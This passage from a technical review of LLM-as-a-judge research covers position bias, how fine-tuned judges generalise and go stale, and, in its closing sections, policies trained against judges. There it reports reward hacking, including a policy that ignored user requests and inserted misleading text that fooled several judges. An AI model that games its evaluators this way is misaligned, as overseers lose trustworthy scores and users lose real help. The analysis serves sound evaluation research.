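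When a judge compares several answers, the order in which it sees them can decide which one wins. Averaging over different orderings instead of using one fixed order changed the top answer for 15% to 41% of prompts. This averaging is a better remedy than longer reasoning. Three orderings gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten gave, and five gave 87%.

### Which tasks benefit

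For mathematics and code, reasoning is usually worth the extra computation. Turning it on changed 16.6% of Qwen3-4B's verdicts in this category from wrong to right and only 1.7% from right to wrong. In the Chat Hard category, the figures were 22.5% and 4.0%. Jayarao and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B in 23 languages, and reasoning raised its average accuracy in every one.

Reasoning helps much less on ordinary chat questions, where the judge corrected 2.7% of its verdicts but changed another 1.8% from right to wrong. A developer could therefore leave reasoning off for easy pairs and use it only for hard ones. For subjective questions in general, R1's losses to majority claims show that reasoning gives only partial protection, since a judge can't check a preference the way it can check a calculation.

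Safety judgments depend on a policy, and longer reasoning can't supply a policy the judge lacks. On RewardBench's safety pairs, Qwen3-4B reached 95.3% accuracy with a detailed rubric and no reasoning, but 87.7% with reasoning and no rubric. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 84.5% and 71.7%. The smallest model did worse with the rubric than with the plain prompt, which suggests that a judge needs some ability before it can apply written rules.

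Some of the newest judges have less position bias for reasoning to remove. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 had a position bias of only 0.004 on MT-Bench even with its built-in reasoning switched off.

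## Do fine-tuned judges still work on new formats, new questions and newer models?

Fine-tuned judges keep most of their accuracy when the questions or the judged models change, but many fail when the judging format changes. In the most detailed study, the strongest judge's position-consistent accuracy was about 10 points lower on unfamiliar questions, and about 6 points lower when it was trained on older models' answers instead of newer ones'. A judge trained to score single answers can do worse than guessing when it has to choose between two.

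### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the examples a judge learned from and the ones it later judges. The judging task, the questions or the answers can differ. Suppose a judge has learned to pick the better of two answers to school mathematics questions, where models from 2023 wrote all the answers.

- The task shifts if a developer asks the judge to score one answer from 1 to 10, or to judge safety instead of overall quality.
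- The questions shift if they move from arithmetic to law.
- The answers shift when newer models write them. An old model might get 17 × 24 wrong through a slip in addition, while a newer model's mistakes are more likely to occur deep in a long solution that otherwise reads well. Training a policy against the judge shifts the answers too, towards whatever the judge overrates.

These shifts often happen together, since a new benchmark can bring new questions, new models and a new scoring rule. Older research on reward models had already found problems with new kinds of questions and with answers from new models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* reports that one model trained on mathematics still worked on physics and chemistry but did much worse on psychology and history, and that reward models derived from DPO lost up to 7% accuracy on answers from a different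 policy.

### A different judging task

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four judges from 2023 on each other's test sets, changing the prompts as little as possible. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to score one, and Auto-J to do both. The first three columns below give the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels. The last gives the correlation between the judge's scores and the labelled scores, where 1 is the maximum.

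| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B, choosing between answers | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | – |
| Prometheus-13B, scoring each answer | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

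The pairwise judges stayed fairly accurate on each other's test pairs. On PandaLM's own test, JudgeLM nearly matched PandaLM, and Auto-J did better than PandaLM. The large losses came when judges trained for pairwise judging were used for pointwise judging, or the reverse. Prometheus was right on 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs when it picked an answer directly, but on 54.2% when it scored each answer separately and a program compared the scores. It could evidently tell many of the answers apart and failed mainly because the format was unfamiliar. Ties between its whole-number scores may explain part of the remaining gap.

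The high scores that JudgeLM and Prometheus got on their own tests also call for caution, because GPT-4 supplied the labels. Prometheus matched those labels better than a later version of GPT-4 did, but that doesn't make it the better judge.

The four judges, which had trained on single questions and answers, also did worse than GPT-4 on longer conversations. They scored between 48.7% and 55.2% on MT-Bench's two-turn conversations, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. JudgeLM's sensitivity to references it had not trained with is a milder example of the same dependence on the training format.

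### Worse than guessing on LLMBar

LLMBar keeps the pairwise format, but in four of its five sets the wrong output looks better on the surface, for example because it is more fluent or longer. In one of these four, Neighbor, the wrong output is a good response to a similar but different instruction. The fifth set, Natural, contains ordinary pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50.

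| LLMBar set | JudgeLM-7B | PandaLM-7B | Auto-J-13B | Prometheus-7B | DeBERTa classifier | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 62.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 62.0 | 93.5 |
| Neighbor | 23.1 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 22.4 | 26.9 | 64.2 |
| GPTInst | 26.1 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 42.4 | 76.6 |
| GPTOut | 46.8 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 27.7 | 55.3 | 76.6 |
| Manual | 28.3 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 34.8 | 75.0 |

JudgeLM was within two points of GPT-4 on JudgeLM's own test but 41 points behind it on the Neighbor set. Its score of 23.1% on the Neighbor set is far enough below chance to suggest a systematic preference for the wrong output, though some of the errors may be ties, since JudgeLM scores each answer. JudgeLM's own test could not have revealed this weakness if the more polished answer there was usually the better one.

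Huang and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from language modelling, because a model trained to write fluent, wordy text may also come to prefer it. They point to DeBERTa, a much smaller model that reads text without generating it, which did better than all four judges on every adversarial set. But DeBERTa still scored well below chance on three of those sets, so the preference probably comes partly from the judging data, as the length preference did in other judges.

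### Instructions that no longer matter

A prompted judge can assess factual accuracy or safety instead of overall quality if instructed to. To test whether fine-tuned judges can too, Huang and colleagues gave Auto-J and Prometheus prompts written for a specific criterion and compared the results with those from the original prompts. The table shows accuracy in percent. The first three tests cover made-up facts, ToxicChat covers toxic messages, and SALAD-Bench contains pairs that differ in safety.

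| Test | Auto-J, original prompt | Auto-J, specific prompt | Prometheus, original prompt | Prometheus, specific prompt | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions | 59.6 | 58.3 | 48.9 | 47.9 | 72.5 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 53.5 | 53.1 | 46.6 | 44.5 | 72.0 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 64.5 | 63.1 | 53.4 | 51.0 | 84.5 |
| ToxicChat | 87.7 | 87.4 | 81.2 | 77.1 | 94.5 |
| SALAD-Bench | 71.8 | 86.9 | – | – | 98.8 |

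Naming the criterion in the prompt slightly lowered accuracy in eight of the nine comparisons. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges had lost the ability to follow general instructions. They don't discuss the exception, SALAD-Bench, where the specific prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy by 15 points. This was the only one of the five tests in which Auto-J compared two answers, so it may still follow instructions in that format. Prometheus's failure is more surprising because its training data contained thousands of different criteria.

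When JudgeLM and PandaLM were asked to explain before judging, both kept to their trained format and wrote no explanation first. The same request raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 64.4% to 70.0%.

Worked examples in the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on that test from 68.2% to 41.1%. Huang and colleagues contrast this with large gains for the proprietary models, but their figures for those models are mixed. Worked examples helped GPT-3.5 on one test and hurt it on another, and they cut GPT-4's accuracy from 75.8% to 64.9%. The failure to reason on request is therefore better evidence of lost flexibility than the drop in accuracy with worked examples is.

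### Are these judges just classifiers?

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on one task with one prompt turns a language model into a narrow classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories and can do nothing else. To test this, they trained three new models on each judge's data:

- Vicuna-7B, writing its verdict as text in the usual way
- Vicuna-7B with a new output layer that produces only a category or a score
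- DeBERTa with such an output layer, at about a twentieth of Vicuna's size

The text-writing version barely came out ahead, which suggests that the judges made little use of a language model's wider abilities. On JudgeLM's test, the three models scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. On PandaLM's, they scored 72.4%, 70.9% and 72.3%. DeBERTa fell clearly behind only on Auto-J's test (31.7% against 47.6%), where many examples were probably too long for it to read in full.

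The three trained models' verdicts were also closer to one another's than to GPT-4's. On JudgeLM's test, Huang and colleagues measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 100 when two sets of verdicts are identical. It was 83 to 85 between the trained models and about 65 between them and GPT-4. On Prometheus's test, the scores the trained models gave correlated at 0.95 or higher with one another and at about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

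This is good evidence that the ability to generate text added little on familiar data. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside the judge, because any three models that fit the same labels well must largely agree. It also doesn't show that fine-tuning always has this effect, because these judges each learned from one dataset, mostly in a single format. Later recipes such as *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* mix several judging tasks for this reason.

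### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A fine-tuned judge is cheap and accurate on familiar cases, so a developer could keep it for those and send the rest to a stronger model. Huang and colleagues call their version CascadedEval. It estimates how unsure the judge is from the entropy of its output, which measures how widely the probability is spread over possible tokens:

H = −(1/T) × Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

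Here pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at step t, and T is the number of tokens in the judgment. A step at which the judge splits its probability 90 to 10 between two tokens has an entropy of 0.33, while an even split gives 0.69. The method then subtracts the entropy of the base model on the same judgment, to isolate the confidence that fine-tuning added. (The paper's text treats high values as confident, so its formula seems to lack a minus sign.)

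The half of the cases with the least confident verdicts go to GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels.

| Judge | SALAD-Bench | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B alone | 82.8 | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 69.7 |
| JudgeLM-7B with the cascade | 96.4 | 84.5 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4 alone | 98.8 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 78.9 |

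Most of the gain comes from using GPT-4 on half the cases. Sending a random half to GPT-4 would average about 74.3%, midway between the two judges, so choosing the doubtful half adds roughly another 3 points. Subtracting the base model's entropy made little difference. On SALAD-Bench, JudgeLM was more accurate on the cases it kept when they were chosen by plain entropy (95.1%) than when the base model's entropy was subtracted (91.6%).

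The cascade depends on the judge being unsure when it is wrong. A judge with a strong preference for polished answers may be confident in the verdicts it gets wrong on LLMBar, and Huang and colleagues did not report the cascade's results on that benchmark. The method does not require GPT-4, though, so a developer today could use a newer model for the second stage.

### Testing judges on newer models' answers

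*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* keeps the task fixed and studies how judges handle new questions and newer models. Its questions all have known answers and come from two datasets: DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law.

The researchers collected 20 answers to each question from each of nine models, which they divided into weak and strong generators. The weak generators, such as Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, solved 17 to 26% of the mathematics problems per attempt, and the strong ones, such as Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, solved 42 to 50%. The strong models are mostly newer, so the weak group represents the models available when a developer trains a judge and the strong group represents those released later.

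Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect answer from the same generator, so the judge can't use differences in style between two models as a shortcut. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B with SFT, DPO or both, once on answers from weak generators and once on answers from strong ones. No judge trained on its own base model's answers. On MMLU-Pro, they used only the two Mistral models.

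Let J_weak and J_strong be the two trained judges, and let Acc_weak and Acc_strong be their position-consistent accuracy on the two kinds of answers. Three differences then describe how well a judge ages:

future-proofing = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

refresh advantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

backward compatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

For example, Mistral-24B trained with SFT and DPO on weak answers scored 71.4% on new weak answers and 65.2% on strong ones. The version trained on strong answers scored 68.5% on the weak answers and 71.1% on the strong ones. Future-proofing is therefore 65.2 − 71.4 = −6.2 points, the refresh advantage is 71.1 − 65.2 = +5.9 points, and backward compatibility is 68.5 − 71.4 = −2.9 points.

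The next table gives all the results for mathematics, in percentage points, on questions that the judges had not trained on.

| Base model | Training | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT and DPO | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
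| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT and DPO | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT and DPO | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 |

### Do judges go stale?

Every judge trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones, and the researchers conclude that such judges are not future-proof. But the strong answers are also harder to judge, because they come from harder questions. A question is kept for a generator only if the generator got it right at least once and wrong at least once in 20 attempts. This removes the easy questions that strong generators always solve and the hard questions that weak generators never solve.

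Most of the trained judges' apparent ageing may come from the harder test. The untrained models had no training answers that could become outdated, yet they scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the strong answers. They lost 3.5 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. The comparison is inexact because some untrained models were already close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their scores could not fall much further.

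The refresh advantage is better evidence because it compares two judges on the same pairs. It was positive in all nine cases, averaging 5.5 points for the recipes that used DPO and 1.1 for SFT alone. Matching the training answers to the judged ones does seem to help, because the refreshed judges lost an average of 1.1 points on the old answers. If strong answers were just better training material, those judges should have improved on the old answers too. But part of the benefit may come from training on harder questions, since the same filter shaped the training data.

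The mathematics results show no clear effect of judge size, although the study infers that larger judges benefit more from fresh data. Its text attributes the largest gain, 7.6 points, to Mistral-24B with DPO, but its results table lists that gain for Ministral-8B with SFT and DPO, and a gain of 4.4 points for Mistral-24B with DPO. Among the judges trained with DPO alone, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gained the most.

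The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where refreshing the training data gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. The refreshed judges also did an average of 0.7 points better on old answers there. Better training material may therefore explain more of the gain on knowledge questions than on mathematics.

### Replacing an old judge

For a developer who wants to judge new models, the gain of about four points on new answers outweighs the average loss of about one point on old ones. According to the study's abstract, judges trained with DPO consistently improve on old answers, but Mistral-24B lost 2.3 points on them.

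Two judges with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts. If each is wrong on 30 of 100 pairs and never on the same ones, they disagree on 60 pairs. A company that tracks its chatbot's win rate over several years could therefore see the figure change because it replaced the judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) examined this problem on four datasets, using prompted judges that ranged from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters for Qwen3 and from M2 to M2.7 for successive MiniMax releases. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a reliable gain over the previous judge. When changing judges, it is safest to have the new one judge the old answers again, so that all the scores come from the same judge.

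### Updating instead of retraining

A developer can also continue training the old judge on newer answers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* tested this on mathematics with DPO. The table shows position-consistent accuracy in percent, again on unseen questions. "Updated" judges trained on weak answers first and then on strong ones.

| Base model | Weak answers: J_weak | Weak answers: updated | Weak answers: J_strong | Strong answers: J_weak | Strong answers: updated | Strong answers: J_strong |
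|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4 | 40.1 | 39.6 | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 56.4 | 55.3 | 57.2 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-24B | 68.6 | 66.8 | 66.3 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

The update helped Llama on strong answers but had almost no effect on the two Mistral models. All three stayed 3.7 to 4.3 points behind the judges trained on strong answers from the start. The study reports that the advantage of retraining approaches zero for the Mistral models, but these figures do not support that claim.

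Future-proofing improved from −3.2 to −0.8 points for Mistral-24B, but 1.7 points of that improvement came from lower accuracy on weak answers and only 0.7 from higher accuracy on strong ones. Because a judge can improve on this measure by getting worse at judging weak answers, the accuracies themselves are more informative.

These results use a β of 1.0 in the DPO loss, which keeps the judge close to its starting point. With a β of 0.1, Llama improved slightly more on strong answers, but Mistral-24B fell to 62.4%, below where it started. Continued training is therefore not a reliable substitute for retraining from scratch.

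### Unseen questions

To isolate the effect of new questions, the researchers tested each judge on new answers to questions from its training set and on answers to unseen questions. The generators were the same in both tests. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the unseen mathematics questions for judges trained and tested on strong answers.

| Base model | Untrained | SFT | DPO | SFT and DPO |
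|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −4.2 | −2.8 | −5.9 |
| Ministral-8B | +0.4 | +0.6 | −5.5 | −6.4 |
| Mistral-24B | +0.3 | −2.4 | −9.4 | −10.2 |

The untrained models did about equally well on both sets, so the unseen questions were not harder. The trained judges lost an average of 5.1 points on the unseen questions, slightly more than they lost in mathematics from training on outdated answers. Judges trained and tested on weak answers lost 4.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, the losses ranged from 1.1 to 4.5 points.

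A likely explanation is that the judges memorised solutions. If 408 is the preferred answer in every training pair for 17 × 24, a judge can pick any new answer that ends in 408 without checking the working. This would also explain why the largest model, which can memorise more, lost the most. The researchers did not test for memorised answers, so this remains a guess.

They note that SFT generalised best, but it had also taught the judges least. On unseen questions, Mistral-24B rose from 38.0% to 47.7% with SFT alone and to 71.1% with SFT and DPO. Even the recipe whose improvement shrank most on unseen questions gained 33 points there, about three quarters of the 44 it gained on familiar ones. Developers should still hold back whole questions when testing a judge, since testing it on new answers to old questions would make it look up to 10 points better than it is.

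All of these questions have one checkable answer, so the results are little evidence about essays or advice, where a new model may differ more in tone and layout than in correctness. The newest generators date from early 2025, and the gap between them and today's strongest models may be wider than the gap in the experiment. The study also leaves out judges trained by reinforcement learning, which have since become common.

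### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

The best direct comparison comes from judges of images. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 vision model on six yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether an image matches its description or is unsafe. They trained one version on all six tasks with SFT and another with GRPO, then tested both on MJ-Bench, where the judge has to choose between two images. Both versions therefore faced a familiar task in a new format, much as Prometheus had.

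The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives both possible verdicts equal weight.

| Judge | Average on the six training tasks | Choosing the better match | Choosing the safer image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.3 | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| SFT | 79.9 | 55.8 | 49.4 |
| GRPO | 79.7 | 60.6 | 82.2 |

The SFT and GRPO judges did equally well on the tasks they were trained on. In the new format, the SFT judge fell to about chance on safety, far below the base model, while the GRPO judge beat the base model by 9 points. On matching images to text, the GRPO judge's advantage over the base model was only 1.2 points.

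Wu and colleagues credit reinforcement learning, but the GRPO judge also wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, and the SFT judge apparently did not. Either difference could explain the result. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) raises the same problem with the popular claim that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. One influential experiment behind that claim used training without long chains of thought, and another used only brief training. A fairer comparison would use an SFT judge trained on full reasoning.

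Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a judge that works everywhere. Qian and colleagues ran general-purpose and specialised judges on the same four benchmarks, and the table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Specialised training | *JudgeBench* | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 57.7 | 78.8 | 65.7 | 38.1 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Reinforcement learning | 55.8 | 76.3 | 66.5 | 37.8 |
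| CompassJudger2-7B | SFT and reinforcement learning | 63.4 | 89.2 | 75.3 | 40.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 63.1 | 84.5 | 73.6 | 41.7 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B | SFT | 63.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 41.7 |
| Llama-70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | None | 67.1 | 89.9 | 85.2 | 42.9 |

JudgeLRM-7B, a judge trained by reinforcement learning, was slightly worse than the ordinary Qwen model of the same size on three of four benchmarks, whereas CompassJudger2 was better on all four. The Self-Taught Evaluator beat Llama-3.3-70B by 6 points on RewardBench, where its developers reported their main results, and by about a point or less elsewhere. It started from an older Llama, so its training may have helped somewhat more than these margins suggest. The distilled Llama, which was trained to reason but not specifically to judge, beat both the Self-Taught Evaluator and Llama-3.3-70B on three benchmarks and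 came within a point of the leader on RewardBench.

Reasoning may therefore matter more for transfer than the training method. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes a scalar reward model that reads a chain of thought before it computes its score. On benchmarks outside its training data, it beat a plain scalar model and a generative one. It scored 92.7% on the mathematics part of PPE Correctness and 70.0% on the graduate science questions, compared with 86.0% and 65.9% for the 70-billion-parameter J1. These are the developers' own results, and the base models differ.

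Generative judges, which write out their judgments, have also done well across subjects. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared scalar and generative models in 14 domains, testing versions of each that judged the whole solution or its individual steps. Generative models that judged the whole solution were the most reliable and brought gains in every domain, but those that judged each step were not competitive.

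*OpenReward* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a judge to retrieve evidence before judging long answers. The paper reports that this judge, trained on only 27,000 examples, clearly beat RM-R1 and JudgeLRM-7B on unfamiliar tests. It attributes this partly to the retrieved evidence, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

When a judge works in one known domain, a small amount of data from that domain may be enough to adapt it. Qian and colleagues further trained their 14-billion-parameter judge on 200 to 500 examples related to each benchmark. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.9% on JudgeBench, from 87.5% to 90.0% on RM-Bench, and by 1 to 2 points on the other two benchmarks.

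## What happens when a language model is trained against such a judge?

When a language model, called the policy, is trained against a judge, it tends to learn the judge's errors along with its standards. In the most detailed study, judges that scored answers without reasoning eventually gave their policies near-perfect marks, while a stronger reference judge marked the same policies down. Policies trained against the better reasoning judges scored well with both their own judges and the reference judge, but at least the strongest of these policies had learned to mislead judges instead of writing better answers.

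Reward hacking means raising the judge's score without getting better by the standard the judge stands for.

### Why training is a harder test than a benchmark

When a language model is trained against a judge, its answers change in response to the judge's scores. If the judge overrates some kind of answer, the model writes more of that kind, so the judge's error affects a growing share of the answers. On a benchmark, the answers are fixed, and each mistake affects only one item.

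Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a question and the judge gives seven of them 6 out of 9. The eighth is no better, but it contains something the judge overrates and gets a 9. GRPO assigns the eighth answer an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. If only one answer in 1,000 has this feature, the flaw will barely show up on a benchmark, but training can still make such answers the norm.

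*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also argues that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark of other models' answers can be misleading, because during training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics using a judge that had no reference answers. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. The final gap of 74 points is close to the maximum possible at that accuracy, which is 80 points if the judge accepts every answer. For a model that was right 95% of the time, the gap could be at most 5 points. The experiment suppressed the models' reasoning, which helps explain their low accuracy.

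Best-of-N selection is a milder test because the model that writes the answers is not trained on the scores. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its benchmark predict best-of-N results well but are not enough to predict the results of reinforcement learning, which also depend on the training setup.

### A controlled experiment

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied general requests whose answers a program can't check. They needed a standard that could score many thousands of answers, so they chose gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. This reference judge labelled the training data for smaller judges and later scored the policies trained against those judges.

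The reference judge gave each answer a score from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples. The smaller judges were Qwen3 models. Non-reasoning judges with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned by SFT to write only the score. Reasoning judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters first learned to imitate the reference judge's chain of thought as well as its score, which is a form of distillation. They then trained with GRPO and the reward

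R = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where s is the reference judge's score, ŝ is the smaller judge's, and 81 is the largest possible squared error. If the reference score is 8, a judge that says 6 earns 0.95 and one that says 2 earns 0.56. The GRPO stage mostly improved formatting. Before it, 5 to 10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, and afterwards fewer than 1% were.

Liu and colleagues used these judges to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B policies with GRPO, on prompts that were new to the judges. The reward was the judge's probability-weighted mean score. At intervals, both the training judge and the reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

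### Judges that score without reasoning

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then collapsed.

The collapse happened with judges of every size, up to 14 billion parameters, although larger judges delayed it and allowed a higher peak first. Liu and colleagues also penalised the Llama policy for moving away from its starting point, trying four different penalty weights, but it still hacked the 14-billion-parameter judge.

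A developer could stop training at the peak, but would need an independent measure to find it, because the training judge's score keeps rising past that point.

### Reasoning judges

Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also reached nearly the maximum score from their own judge, but their scores from the reference judge kept rising. Progress was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sped up sharply.

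Reasoning did not help every judge this much. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the reference scores still fell eventually, though less severely than with the non-reasoning judge of that size. Liu and colleagues also used Qwen3-4B as a judge, with reasoning on but without training it for that role. It soon gave the policies high scores, but their scores from the reference judge improved little.

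### What the strongest policy had learned

Liu and colleagues then read the outputs of the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In more than 100 examples, the policy consistently did not do what the user had asked and included misleading text that led the judge to treat this failure as a good response. Finding such a trick would explain a sudden jump in the policy's scores.

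The reference judge's prompt already told it to look for answers crafted to win a high score and mark them as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target this pattern, and gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment, GPT-4.1, which compared each model's answers with those of a baseline model on the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The table gives scores in percent, with the benchmark's correction for style. The last row is a Llama policy trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs.

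| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.5 | 47.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise 4B reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise 8B reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |

An 8-billion-parameter model thus appeared to write better than DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. Arena-Hard-V2 uses a different judge, different prompts and pairwise comparison, so the policy had learned a strategy that works on more than the judge it was trained against. The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the experiment doesn't show whether the strategy would work on current frontier judges.

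The pairwise version used an 8-billion-parameter judge and rewarded each answer by the share of other answers in its group that it beat. Each group of eight answers has 28 pairs, so training took about six times as long as pointwise training, and Liu and colleagues ran it on a smaller scale. As in pointwise training, the non-reasoning judge led to obvious reward hacking, while the reasoning judge produced a policy that scored highly by misleading judges. Without the correction for style, that policy scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts.

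Liu and colleagues describe the reasoning judges as more effective because the policies trained against them did well by the reference standard. But for a developer, this outcome may be worse than a visible failure. A second, stronger judge would have exposed the problem in policies trained against a non-reasoning judge, but it made the same mistake as the reasoning judge, and the researchers found the problem only by reading the outputs.

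### Which part of the recipe mattered

Liu and colleagues varied the judges' training to find out why the reasoning judges did so well. They measured each judge's agreement with the reference judge by Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The table shows alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means identical scores and 0 means agreement no better than chance. All the judges score one answer at a time.

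| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then collapse |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then collapse |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distillation and GRPO | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, distilled from low-effort reasoning | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
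| 8B, distilled from medium-effort reasoning | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| 8B, distilled from high-effort reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The judges trained by GRPO alone wrote a chain of thought before scoring, but they were not trained on the reference judge's reasoning. Policies hacked them much as they hacked the non-reasoning judges. Reasoning before scoring was therefore not enough to prevent this hacking, and the judges also needed distillation from the reference judge.

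Rubrics were meant to pass on some of the same knowledge without a chain of thought. The reference judge wrote a list of criteria for each request, and the 14-billion-parameter judge received the list during both its own training and the policy's. The rubrics raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 for an untrained Qwen3-14B and by about two points for the trained judge, but they didn't stop the hacking.

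The amount of reasoning also mattered. The judge distilled from the reference model's low-effort setting wrote an average of 43 tokens before the score, compared with 200 for medium effort and 982 for high. Policies trained against the low-effort judge reached high rewards faster, and hacked their judge more severely, than those trained against the medium-effort one. Training data may explain part of this difference, because the low-effort judge had about 125,000 training examples and the other two had about 165,000.

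Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising the reasoning, not just the final score, can be critical. The results fit a less favorable explanation equally well. A judge that learns to reason like the reference judge may also learn its errors. A policy that exploits those errors will then score well with both judges, whereas a judge trained only on scores is more likely to make errors that the reference judge doesn't share. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because gpt-oss-120b supplied both the reasoning and the final test, but human ratings of the policies could.

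### Why similar agreement hid large differences

The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge with distillation agreed with the reference only 0.8 points more than the one without it, but training policies against the two judges led to opposite results. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the reference more than either of them, and policies hacked it too.

One reason is the choice of test answers. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 examples from the same collection as the training data, with answers written by ordinary language models that were not being trained against a judge. If one ordinary answer in 1,000 has a feature that the judge badly overrates, a random sample of 738 has a 48% chance of containing no such answer. A policy writes at least 1.2 million answers in 1,200 training steps, so many of them will have the feature.

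Averaging also hides flaws in a judge. Suppose one judge is off by one point on 81 test answers and exact on the rest, while another is exact on all but one worthless answer, which it scores 9 instead of 0. Both have a total squared error of 81, so their agreement with the reference is practically the same. The small errors would have little effect on training, particularly if they fall in both directions, but the large one could lead the policy to give the worthless answer as its standard response.

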